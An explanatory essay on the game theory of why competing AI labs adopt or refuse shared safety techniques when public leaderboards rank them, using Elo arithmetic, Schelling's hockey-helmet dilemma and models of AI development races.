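# Why competing AI labs adopt or refuse shared safety techniques when they are publicly ranked

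## The choice a ranked lab faces

AI labs are companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. They compete for customers and for places on public leaderboards, which rank models by how well they answer questions or carry out tasks. The labs also research how to make models safer and publish much of that work, so other labs can often use a method that one lab invents. Each lab decides for itself whether to adopt the method, and leaderboards affect that decision because a safety method can change a model's score.

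On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a site where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, put Meta's highest-rated model at 1,512 points and Anthropic's at 1,507, which placed the two labs second and third behind Google. Suppose, as an invented example, that another lab publishes a training technique that makes models less willing to help with crimes but lowers their scores by six points. If only Meta uses it, Meta falls to 1,506 and Anthropic passes it. If both use it, Meta keeps its five-point lead. If only Anthropic uses it, the lead grows to eleven points. Meta's choice therefore depends on what it expects Anthropic to do, how much it values second place, and how much it values the technique apart from any ranking.

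In this example, Meta is the leading lab, the one with the higher score before the technique arrives, and Anthropic is the trailing lab. The gap is the leading lab's score minus the trailing lab's.

### Shared techniques and the alignment tax

A shared safety technique is a method for making models safer that labs other than its developer can use. Some techniques are used during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Others, such as filters on inputs and outputs, are added to a finished model. A lab may fail to use a technique even when it has access to it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, attacked four leading models. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that every weakness it found belonged to a known class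 of attack, and that other labs were already running defences against these attacks in their products. An attacker could still break two of the four models for less than $300.

The alignment tax is the lost performance, extra computing or delay that results from using a safety technique. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) takes the term from a 2022 paper on RLHF by Ouyang and colleagues. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites recent research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy.

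A leaderboard may show only part of the tax. A filter that doubles the computing bill without changing the answers costs money but does not lower the score. A model that has learnt to refuse more requests, however, may lose votes when it refuses. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyses nearly 50,000 comparisons from the site, formerly called Chatbot Arena, to see how users respond to refusals. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same site to estimate how refusal policies shift market share between models. The score effect is the change, positive or negative, that a technique makes to an adopter's score, measured in points.

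### Rankings in use in late 2026

A public relative ranking is a published ordering of models or labs in which one can rise only if another falls. The main rankings of capability in late 2026 are these:

- Arena's text leaderboard, which covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes in November.
- The Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations across knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out.
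- The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for performance across many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Models*, a public database, an OpenAI model led in the autumn with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's best.

Other rankings order models or labs by safety:

- Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts give nine companies letter grades on the basis of 37 indicators.
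- FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards.
- The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which averages tests of such things as deception and resistance to attack. Lower is safer, and the AI Safety Newsletter put Claude Opus 4.5 first in December 2025 with 33.6.
- An "Alignment" category that Arena now lists among its rankings of AI agents.

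Several of these rankings use absolute measures. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade each company against a fixed standard, so in principle all nine could earn an A. But a company's place still depends on how the others score. In the July 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

### Payoffs, dominant choices and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a player's overall result under a given combination of choices. A choice is dominant when it gives a player the better payoff whatever the others do.

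*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simplified AI race with rules from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. In each round, two companies each pick Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. A company that plays Safe earns 1.0 if its rival is also Safe and 0.6 if its rival is Unsafe. A company that plays Unsafe earns 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2.0 against an Unsafe one. Unsafe is therefore the dominant choice in every round, because it earns more whatever the rival picks.

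An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. When every player has a dominant choice, the only equilibrium is for each to make that choice. In a single round of the race, the equilibrium is for both companies to choose Unsafe, and each gets 2.0.

This is not yet a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) gives four conditions for one. Each player has a dominant choice. Each also has a fixed preference about what the other does. The choice each player wants to make is the one they do not want the other to make. Both players do better if both give up their dominant choice than if both make it. A round of the race meets every condition except the last, since two Safe companies earn only 1.0 each. Unsafe play does have a downside in that game, but it comes later, from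 a risk that each company builds up over the rounds.

The missing fourth condition matters for labs. Unless it holds for their own payoffs, they have no common interest in a rule that would make them all adopt a safety technique. Each lab may do better by refusing the technique whatever the others do, yet the labs as a group may be no worse off, by their own accounts, when they all refuse, even if the public is.

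### Schelling's hockey helmets

Schelling began his paper with ice hockey. Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, and in 1969 *Newsweek* explained why players still would not choose to wear helmets. The star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one. Don Awrey, shaken by the sight of Green, said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that people who watched the games on Boston television knew that he did not.

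A hockey player who wears a helmet when no one else does is safer but gives up a little performance to his opponents. If all the players wear one, they give up the same amount, so no one is at a disadvantage and everyone is safer. A player can therefore sensibly skate without a helmet and still want a rule requiring helmets. Schelling called the result an inefficient equilibrium, in which everyone does the best he can given what the others do, but everyone would be better off if they all did the opposite.

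According to a 2005 Taipei Times column about Schelling, hockey players almost always back a helmet rule when they vote in secret. Schelling's own evidence in 1973 was weaker, because it was one player's account of how most of the others felt. The logic holds either way, but how well it described real hockey players is less certain.

For larger groups, Schelling defined *k* as the smallest number of members who gain by all making the sacrifice even if nobody else does. If *k* is the size of the whole league, an agreement is worth signing only if everyone signs. If *k* is smaller, part of the league can make the sacrifice and be better off, even if its members resent the free riders. For labs, the question is whether two or three could together adopt a technique that requires a sacrifice and still gain if the rest decline.

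Ranked labs face the same basic problem as the players in the hockey case. Some safety techniques make a lab lose ground to its rivals if it adopts them alone, but much of that loss disappears if the rivals adopt them too, as with Meta and Anthropic above. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

A safety technique can raise a model's score, whereas the players feared that helmets could only hurt their game. The same ratings that are used to train a model to refuse abusive requests can also train it to write answers that people like, which can help it on Arena, where people vote on the answers. When a technique raises the score and has little other downside, adopting it is the dominant choice, so the lab faces no dilemma.

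Schelling's basic model also assumes that all players have the same payoffs and that none ranks above another. Labs differ in how much of a burden a technique is to them and in where they rank before it arrives. Later in the paper, Schelling let the burden of complying vary from person to person. In one of his diagrams, the thirty per cent with the lightest burden could gain by complying together, even if nobody else did, while the ten per cent with the heaviest burden would stay out. This version is closer to the labs' position, although it still has no player starting ahead of another.

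The two cases also differ in who gets hurt. A player without a helmet risks his own injury, but when an AI model helps with a crime, most of the harm falls on people outside the lab. The lab's private reason to adopt a safety technique may therefore be much weaker than the player's reason to wear a helmet.

Reputation may instead favor adoption, since a lab that adopts a safeguard voluntarily may look responsible, and some customers will pay for that. Athletes can face the opposite reaction. Schelling observed that a player who chooses to wear a helmet can look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Unlike a helmet, though, a training method isn't visible to outsiders, so a lab that wants credit for one has to prove that it uses it.

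### Race to the top, race to the bottom

Anthropic has popularised the phrase "race to the top" for a hopeful view of this competition, in which one lab shows that a model can be both safe and competitive, safety becomes a selling point, and rivals copy the technique to avoid losing customers. This could happen in a kind of situation that Schelling's paper describes alongside the prisoner's dilemma. It has two equilibria, one better than the other, and the better one holds without enforcement once enough people have switched to it. Labs in that position would need outside pressure only until enough of them had switched.

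Tsoy gives a reason to think competition can work this way. In his model, several firms build products on one provider's language model, and accidents such as toxic output or bad legal advice add to a firm's costs. A firm that spends on safety lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This result applies only partly to ranked labs, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that further safety training never makes a model less useful. That assumption rules out the loss of points that makes the labs' choice hard. The provider, whose position is closest to a lab's, may also invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of the safety it supplies.

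On the opposite view, each lab fears losing its place, so it refuses any technique that would lower its score and drops safeguards that its rivals do without. Much of the theory behind this race to the bottom concerns how fast labs develop AI, a related choice, rather than which safety techniques they adopt. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces one strand to Armstrong and colleagues, who showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that when the hazard is low, firms that start out equally safe cannot hold one another to a safe pace permanently. These models bear on adoption mainly when a technique delays a release or lowers a lab's score.

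Experiments with people gave similar results. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in the race were more likely to choose Unsafe, and players also based their choices partly on their opponent's previous move. Because Unsafe play made them faster, the experiment applies only to safety techniques that slow a lab down.

Events in the industry also offer some evidence that rivalry shapes safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments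 had a durable replacement. But a pledge to pause concerns the speed of development, and a lab can withdraw one while still copying its rivals' filters and training methods.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), competition can lead reasonable firms to a less safe result, but liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change that result.

Adoption alone doesn't show which of the two views is right. Under both, a lab would adopt a technique that raises its score or that is required by a common rule, meaning one that binds every competing lab at once. The views differ on techniques that lower a lab's score and that no rule requires. If one lab adopts such a technique and its rivals follow, that is some evidence for a race to the top. If labs pass it over, or drop it when a rival without it moves ahead, the comparison with hockey players fits better.

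## How public rankings reward a higher score

Arena's visitors see two answers, without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the one they like better. Arena then turns millions of these votes into one score per model. The method it uses determines how far a lab's score falls when a safety technique makes its model slightly less popular.

### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors that meet in pairs. The method assumes that each AI model has one fixed strength, and that the difference in strength between two models sets the probability that a voter prefers one to the other. Software then searches for the scores that make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. As Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking*, Arena puts the results on the scale of Elo ratings, the system best known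 from chess. On that scale, model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

where the gap is A's score minus B's.

With a gap of 100 points, the leader wins 64.0% of comparisons, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 1 / 1.562 ≈ 0.640. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 400 gives 90.9%. The formula uses only the gap, so a technique that lowers two labs' scores by the same number of points does not change how often each beats the other.

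Small gaps in score barely change how often a model wins. Meta's five-point lead over Anthropic in November 2026 implies that Meta's model wins 50.7% of comparisons between the two. If Meta alone adopted the technique from the earlier example, which lowers a model's score by six points, that figure would fall to 49.9%. Between evenly matched models, each point changes the win rate by about 0.14 percentage points.

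Places on the leaderboard change much more easily. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the first-ranked model on Arena won only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th. The formula converts that to a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place on average. A model near the top that lost six points would therefore drop about two places, though how often people prefer its answers would barely change.

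### Win-rate and winner-take-all rewards

Whether a lab minds losing two places depends on what it gains from the ranking. The ranking reward, V, is the money and standing split among labs by rank or win rate.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model a reward that changes smoothly. Each lab in their model decides how much to invest in capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Its payoff is

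average win probability against rivals − cost of investment,

where the average covers every rival and every category of task, and some categories can count for more than others. This is a win-rate reward, under which every extra point of score brings a little more. Raman and colleagues don't assume that labs literally chase a leaderboard. They use win rate as a simple measure of how a lab is doing against its competitors.

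In Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), *Leaderboard Incentives*, the reward depends on place instead. A lab's payoff is

R(rank) − c(effort),

where R is the reward for a given place and c is the cost of the work a lab does to raise its score on a particular test. One case they consider is the winner-take-all reward, in which first place brings a prize and every other place brings nothing. In another, the top few places all bring the same prize.

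The two kinds of reward can give a lab opposite reasons to worry about a score loss. Suppose that Meta and Anthropic are the only two labs, that V is $100 million, and that Meta alone adopts a technique costing six points. The table shows the effect on Meta's reward at its actual lead of five points and at an invented lead of 100.

| Meta's lead before adoption | Win-rate reward | Winner-take-all reward |
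|---|---|---|
| 5 points | falls from $50.7m to $49.9m | falls from $100m to zero |
| 100 points | falls from $64.0m to $63.2m | stays at $100m |

With a win-rate reward, Meta loses less than $1 million in either case, so a modest private benefit from the technique would justify adopting it. With a winner-take-all reward, Meta loses nothing if its lead is bigger than the score effect, and loses the whole prize if it isn't.

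Real labs probably face something between these two. Hays and colleagues point out that a prize for first place overall can't explain why labs keep submitting models that have no chance of winning it, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). They assume that labs value first place within many classes, such as open-weight models or models below a certain price. On that view, a six-point drop could cause a lab to lose first place in a class even if it is nowhere near the overall lead.

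### Whether labs respond to their rank

Raman and colleagues compared their theory with Arena's records from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations. They looked at eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For 12 labs with enough releases, they measured how much each new top model improved on its predecessor and how far that predecessor had trailed the best rival in the category.

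Labs improved more where they were further behind. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 labs. The estimate hardly changed when Raman and colleagues corrected for unluckily low scores, which could produce the same pattern by making a model look far behind and its successor look much better.

They also found that the top of the leaderboard had become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. Crowding matters for adoption because the same drop in score moves a model down more places when its rivals' scores are closer together.

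Labs may be responding to rank, but the data also fit a simpler explanation, that labs fix their weakest areas because those are the easiest to improve. Raman and colleagues say their results don't establish that evaluation causes the pattern. When they separated a lab's own weakness from its rival's strength, they found no sign that a stronger rival predicted a stronger new model.

That last finding is only weak evidence against rank-chasing. One extra point raises the win rate by about 0.14 percentage points for a lab level with its rival and by about 0.13 for a lab 100 points behind. A lab that cared only about its win rate would have almost the same reason to improve in both positions, so its behaviour might not depend much on how strong the rival was.

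### Tuning to the test

A lab that loses points by adopting a shared safety technique can accept the loss, reject the technique, or train its model specifically for the test. Many benchmarks publish their questions and let labs choose their own training data, so a lab can train its model on similar questions and raise its score without making the model better at much else.

Chen and colleagues study this as a game. Each model has an underlying quality, and each lab decides how much test-specific training to add. Each addition raises the score by less than the last. They ask whether the labs could ever reach an equilibrium.

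Suppose the labs have reached an equilibrium, where none of them wants to change how much it trains for the test. Better models must then rank above worse ones, because a lab with a better model needs less test-specific training to reach any given score. The lab in last place gains nothing from this training, so it stops. The lab above it can now keep its place without it, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each higher-ranked lab in turn. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which no lab trains for the test.

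But that equilibrium holds only if no lab can gain by overtaking the one just above it. If the extra reward for the higher place exceeds the cost of the training needed to reach it, some lab will start training, and no equilibrium exists. Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally leave labs with no stable choice of effort. The risk is greatest when scores are close together, as they are on very easy and very hard tests. The proof assumes that labs know the quality of one another's models and that scores contain no noise, so it describes a tendency to keep chasing small gains more than it predicts what any particular lab will do.

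Raman and colleagues find the same instability in their model when they make the win probability respond very sharply to score, which makes a win-rate reward nearly winner-take-all. If two labs are level, each gains by investing a little more. If one has pulled ahead and the other has given up, the trailing lab does better by investing enough to pass the leader.

Chen and colleagues examine a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same amount of test-specific training before scoring it. Extra training brings diminishing gains, so a lab must then do far more of it to move up the ranking.

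One experiment used five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, and Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. With no training by the evaluator, 18 further training steps were enough to change the models' ranking. After 3,000 training steps by the evaluator, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 more. The exact size of this second figure is uncertain because it was projected from fitted curves rather than measured. The models also differed greatly in size, whereas the leading labs' models are often close in quality.

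A lab that loses points by adopting a safety technique can pay for test-specific training to regain them. Suppose again that Meta and Anthropic compete for $100 million, and that each point regained this way costs $200,000. The six-point technique leaves Meta one point below Anthropic. Under a winner-take-all reward, Meta can spend $400,000 on two points and retake the lead. Under a win-rate reward, a point is worth only about $144,000, so Meta does better to accept the lower score. Either way, the technique costs Meta far less than the full prize, as long as Anthropic doesn't respond. If Anthropic also pays to raise its score, the two labs enter the chase that Chen and colleagues describe.

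Training a model to regain the points it lost may also undo some of the safety technique's benefit. If voters mark a model down for refusing requests, training it to win votes will push it towards refusing less.

The effect of tune-before-test on this calculation would depend on why the technique lowered the model's score. If the technique only left the model less practised at the test's format, the evaluator's training would restore the lost points without extra work by the lab. If it made the model less capable, the lab could no longer easily hide the loss, and a technique with a real alignment tax would become harder to adopt. The method also requires the evaluator to train every model it ranks, so labs would have to allow this for their private models. It suits fixed benchmarks better than Arena, where visitors bring their own questions.

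### How small a loss a ranking can detect

A score loss can affect a lab's rank only through the published scores, which vary a lot by chance. Models on Arena typically have thousands to tens of thousands of votes each, according to Hays and colleagues. By a rough calculation, chance typically moves the score of a model with 10,000 votes against evenly matched opponents by about 3.5 points in either direction. Two such models must be about ten points apart for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 40,000 votes each, close to Arena's average, the threshold falls to about five points. A six-point loss would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance soon after a release and barely detectable later.

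Fixed benchmarks have a similar problem. The top model in a noisy ranking has usually been lucky as well as capable, so its score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software engineering tasks, and estimated that luck had added 0.9 percentage points to the two leaders' tied score of 79.2%. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, by a median of only 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues could not separate the leaders from 11 other models, so the top group contained 13 of the 173 models.

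Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the model ranked just below it. The data did not support 391 of them, even without adjusting for labs that try several versions of a model in private and publish the one with the luckiest score.

When Hays and colleagues wrote, Arena did not allow ties in rank, so a statistically insignificant difference could still put one lab above another. Under a winner-take-all reward, this noise reduces the leading lab's expected loss from adopting the technique but does not eliminate it. In the $100 million example, if each model has 10,000 votes, Meta's five-point lead gives it about an 85% chance of appearing first. Adopting the technique cuts that chance to about 42%, so Meta's expected reward falls by about $43 million. That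 is less than half the loss without noise, but still about fifty times the loss under a win-rate reward.

Labs can also exploit the noise. Hays and colleagues show that a lab can improve its chances by submitting near-identical copies of a model, because each copy's score varies by chance. They propose that each lab rank its own models in advance and that Arena lower the scores of any whose results contradict that ranking. Fleisig and colleagues found that dishonest voting, slanted choices of question and the addition of irrelevant models could each raise a model by as many as 15 to 20 places, and by up to 45 in combination. They tested this on about 100,000 past votes, far fewer than Arena now has, so the same effort would probably achieve less today. These tricks give an unscrupulous lab other ways to recover places it lost by adopting a safety technique. They also give honest labs a reason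 to doubt that a place they lose by adopting one will go to a better model.

### Whether rank brings customers or money

The size of V is the least certain part of the calculation. Fleisig and colleagues state that rankings affect users' choices, funding decisions and developers' revenue. Hays and colleagues cite reports that consumers, investors and technology companies treat arena rankings as credible. Neither paper measures how much money a higher ranking brings in.

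Researchers who choose models seem to rely on rankings only loosely. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists, nearly all of whom distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide. Colleagues' recommendations mattered more. The pressure to compare results with the best published score was strong in language research and absent in some other fields. Eight interviews are too few to show much about the market, but they suggest that a high rank may get a model considered without getting it chosen.

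OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text that passed through OpenRouter. That range includes far more than the top few models, and usage spread across more models and companies as the leaderboard became crowded.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared OpenRouter's prices with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Each extra point was associated with a price about 3.9% higher, but score alone explained only a tenth of the variation in price. Most usage went to models well below the best available. Market shares moved quickly after new releases, but Anthropic's new Sonnet models took customers mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on rivals.

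Higher-scoring models can sell better even if nobody looks at a leaderboard, because customers may notice that a model is good. For example, Caoui (2025) found in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* that voters on Arena tend to prefer answers from models with high benchmark scores. Voters don't know which models they are judging, so they can't be reacting to rank. They also care about tone, formatting and readability, which benchmarks mostly miss. OpenAI brought back its older GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5 because users still liked its style.

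The noise in rankings would allow a cleaner test of whether rank itself raises sales. When two models are almost equal and luck alone decides which ranks first, any jump in sales for the first would come from its rank. None of these studies makes that comparison. Their sales findings look more like a win-rate reward than a winner-take-all one, since prices rise gradually with score and many models below first place still have plenty of customers.

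## When adoption costs both labs the same number of points

Prices seem to rise gradually with score, so a reward based on win rate is a sensible place to start. Suppose two labs divide a ranking reward, V, of $1,000 million in proportion to their win rates, and the leading lab is 100 points ahead. A university publishes a safety technique that lowers the score of any model that uses it by 30 points. Each lab must decide whether to adopt it without knowing the other's choice. These values are invented, as are the dollar amounts in the variations below.

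An adopter also receives a net private benefit, n, equal to the technique's benefits to it apart from rank, such as fewer incidents, minus the direct costs of using it. For now, we assume n is the same for both labs.

### The four outcomes

If neither lab adopts, the gap stays at 100 points and the leading lab wins 64.0% of comparisons. If both adopt, each loses 30 points, so the gap and the win rate don't change. If only the leading lab adopts, the gap shrinks to 70 points and its win rate falls to 59.9%. If only the trailing lab adopts, the gap grows to 130 points and the leading lab's win rate rises to 67.9%.

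| Who adopts | Gap | Leading lab's payoff | Trailing lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | $640.1m | $359.9m |
| Leading lab only | 70 | $599.4m + n | $400.6m |
| Trailing lab only | 130 | $678.8m | $321.2m + n |
| Both | 100 | $640.1m + n | $359.9m + n |

Adopting costs the leading lab $40.7 million in ranking reward if its rival refuses and $38.8 million if its rival adopts. For the trailing lab, these figures are reversed. They differ because a point changes the win rate slightly more when the labs' scores are closer.

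If n is $20 million, each lab does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so neither adopts, even though each would be $20 million better off if both did. This meets all four of Schelling's conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, including the last, which a single round of the AI race did not meet.

If n is more than $40.7 million, adopting is the dominant choice, so both labs adopt. If n is negative, both refuse and neither would want a common rule. If n is between $38.8 million and $40.7 million, the leading lab wants to do the same as its rival and the trailing lab wants to do the opposite, so whichever choices they make, one of them will want to change.

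The labs' ranking rewards add up to $1,000 million in every row of the table, so a technique that lowers both scores equally does not reduce their combined reward. If only one lab adopts it, some of that lab's reward goes to the other. Together the labs gain from any technique with a positive n, but a lab deciding alone needs n to be about $40 million. Because the loss comes from adopting alone, a common rule would help both labs when n is between zero and about $40 million.

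The range widens as V grows and as the technique lowers scores by more points. At a gap of about 100 points, each point is worth about $1.3 million here, so a technique that lowers scores by six points would need an n of only about $8 million. If V doubled, each of these thresholds would double. When the ranking is more valuable, fewer safety techniques are therefore worth adopting for a lab acting alone, even if the techniques haven't changed.

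The losses cancel only if V stays the same size. If both models became less useful and customers spent 4% less in total, the leading lab would lose $25.6 million of its reward. That is more than its n of $20 million, so it would no longer want both labs to adopt. The losses also don't cancel against a third lab that refuses, because both adopters would lose comparisons to it.

### The SAFE/UNSAFE race

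A well-developed family of models has a similar structure, with speed in place of points. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, describe a race between teams to dominate some field of AI. In each round, a team chooses SAFE, which means paying a cost c for precautions and moving at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which means paying nothing and moving at a higher speed, s. Two teams share a market benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds. A simplified version appears in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, and gives a team these payoffs for one round:

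| Team's choice | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, these are the payoffs from the race in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Two safe teams split the market evenly, as do two unsafe ones, so equal speeds cancel just as equal score losses do. A team that plays SAFE gives up 0.4 of market benefit whatever its rival does. Precautions also lower its payoff by 1.0, even when both teams are safe. In the adoption game's terms, n is −1, so a single round contains no dilemma.

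The dilemma comes from what happens at the end of the race. The first team to finish wins a large prize, B. A safe team needs W rounds to finish, and an unsafe team needs only W/s. But a team that has been unsafe throughout has a probability p_r of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If the prize is 10,000, W is 100 and p_r is 60%, the average payoffs per round are:

| Team's choice throughout | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
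|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | 61.0 | 30.8 |

UNSAFE is still dominant, but two safe teams now do much better than two unsafe ones, so the race as a whole is a prisoner's dilemma.

Han and colleagues ask which behaviour spreads when teams tend to copy others that are doing better. When the prize is large compared with the earnings from each round, the answer depends on p_r. If p_r is below 1 − 1/s, which is 33% at these speeds, unsafe development spreads and also gives teams the best average result. If p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, safe development spreads without outside help. Between these thresholds, teams would do better if all were safe, but copying leads them to be unsafe.

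That middle zone is a prisoner's dilemma only while p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. The payoffs imply that above this threshold, a team facing a safe rival does better to be safe too. A team facing an unsafe rival still does better to be unsafe, because the slower team gets no prize. Between 67% and 78%, teams therefore have a coordination problem. Safe development would last once they reached it, but copying leads them to unsafe development.

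Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it does not help in a short race because the rival is ahead by the time the safe team responds. Adding more teams enlarges the middle zone because it raises the chance that at least one is unsafe and takes the prize. This effect of adding teams depends on the winner taking everything. Under a win-rate reward, a single lab that refuses a technique takes some business from the adopters but leaves them most of it.

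In the race, unlike in the basic adoption game, the loss from an accident also grows with the size of the prize. Suppose the technique's only private benefit is to remove a chance of an accident that would make a lab lose its entire ranking reward. The leading lab would adopt it alone if that chance were above about 6.4%, however large V was, because a larger V raises the value of avoiding the accident as much as it raises the value of the lost points. If an accident would lead only to a fine or bad publicity, a much smaller loss than the whole reward, a larger V still discourages adoption.

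### Punishments, rewards and pledges

In their 2020 paper, Han and colleagues let safe teams slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. If the punishment is strong enough to stop the rival, safe development can prevail throughout the middle zone. But when the risk is low, the same punishment does harm because it suppresses fast development that would have left the teams better off on average. Safe teams could instead reward one another with extra speed, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, and this did not cause the same over-regulation.

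Pledges are another way around the problem. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams that can agree before the race to play SAFE. The agreement takes effect only if both join. If a team joins and then plays UNSAFE, its partner or an outside institution can punish it, but a team that never joined faces no punishment.

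The most successful behaviour then depended on the risk. When the risk was low, teams mostly declined to pledge and developed unsafely, which was also the best outcome for them as a group. At intermediate risk, the most successful teams pledged, kept their word and punished partners who did not. These teams played UNSAFE against anyone who refused to pledge, so refusing brought no advantage over them. When the risk was high, teams were safe without pledging.

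The pledges worked less well when punishing an offender slowed the punisher a lot. When the punisher lost as much speed as the offender, some teams pledged and then cheated.

A pledge of this kind could solve the basic adoption game. With n at $20 million, the leading lab would gain $18.8 million by breaking a pledge that its rival kept, and the trailing lab would gain $20.7 million. A penalty of $21 million would therefore deter both labs from breaking it, and both would want to sign, since each gains $20 million when both adopt. The penalty works only if someone can detect a breach, which is harder with a training method than with speed in the race.

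### When firms do better by choosing differently

A firm can also have a reason not to copy its rival that is unrelated to falling behind. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms that sell in the same market. Each adopts either a high-benefit technology, H, or a low-benefit one, L. A firm gets the full benefit of its technology if its rival chooses the other one, but only a fraction, α, if both choose the same one, because they then compete for the same customers. The fiercer the competition, the lower α is.

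In the table, b is each technology's benefit and c is its cost. The two right-hand columns use values from the paper's simulations: an α of 0.5, a benefit of 2 for L, and a cost of 1 for each technology.

| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Firm's payoff | H has a benefit of 3 | H has a benefit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | αb_H − c_H | 0.5 | 2 |
| H | L | b_H − c_H | 2 | 5 |
| L | H | b_L − c_L | 1 | 1 |
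| L | L | αb_L − c_L | 0 | 0 |

When H has a benefit of 3, a firm does best to choose the opposite of its rival. In each of the two equilibria, only one firm uses H, and each firm prefers to be that one. When H has a benefit of 6, H is dominant, so both firms choose it and earn 2 each. If one chose H and the other chose L, they would earn 6 in total instead of 4, but the firm with L would need compensation.

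The basic adoption game has no such reward for being different, because a rival's adoption barely changes how much a lab loses by adopting and doesn't reduce the private benefit, n. Being different would be rewarded if the private benefit came from a limited group of customers. Suppose that customers who care about safety are worth $60 million to a lab that is the only adopter, but $30 million to each lab if both adopt. One lab would adopt, because $60 million is more than the ranking reward it gives up, and the other would refuse, because $30 million is less. Each lab would prefer the other to adopt.

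This is a problem for the idea of a race to the top. Even if some customers prefer safer labs, the second lab to adopt has to share them with the first, and its share must be worth more than what it loses by falling in rank. In this example, both labs would adopt only if the safety-minded customers were worth more than about $81 million in total.

Ogbo and colleagues let a firm propose a deal before the two choose between H and L. Under the deal, the firm that takes H compensates the one that takes L. The proposer pays a cost to arrange it, and anyone who breaks it pays a penalty. When H has a benefit of 6, a payment of 2 would give each firm 3 if arranging the deal cost nothing. With an arrangement cost of 1, each would get 2.5, which is still more than the 2 they earn when both choose H. With a cost of 2, the deal has no advantage.

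The simulations gave similar results. Firms that proposed deals did well when α was below 0.658 for an arrangement cost of 0.1, below 0.583 for a cost of 1, and below 0.5 for a cost of 2. Above these thresholds, where competition was weaker, deals did little good and could lower average payoffs.

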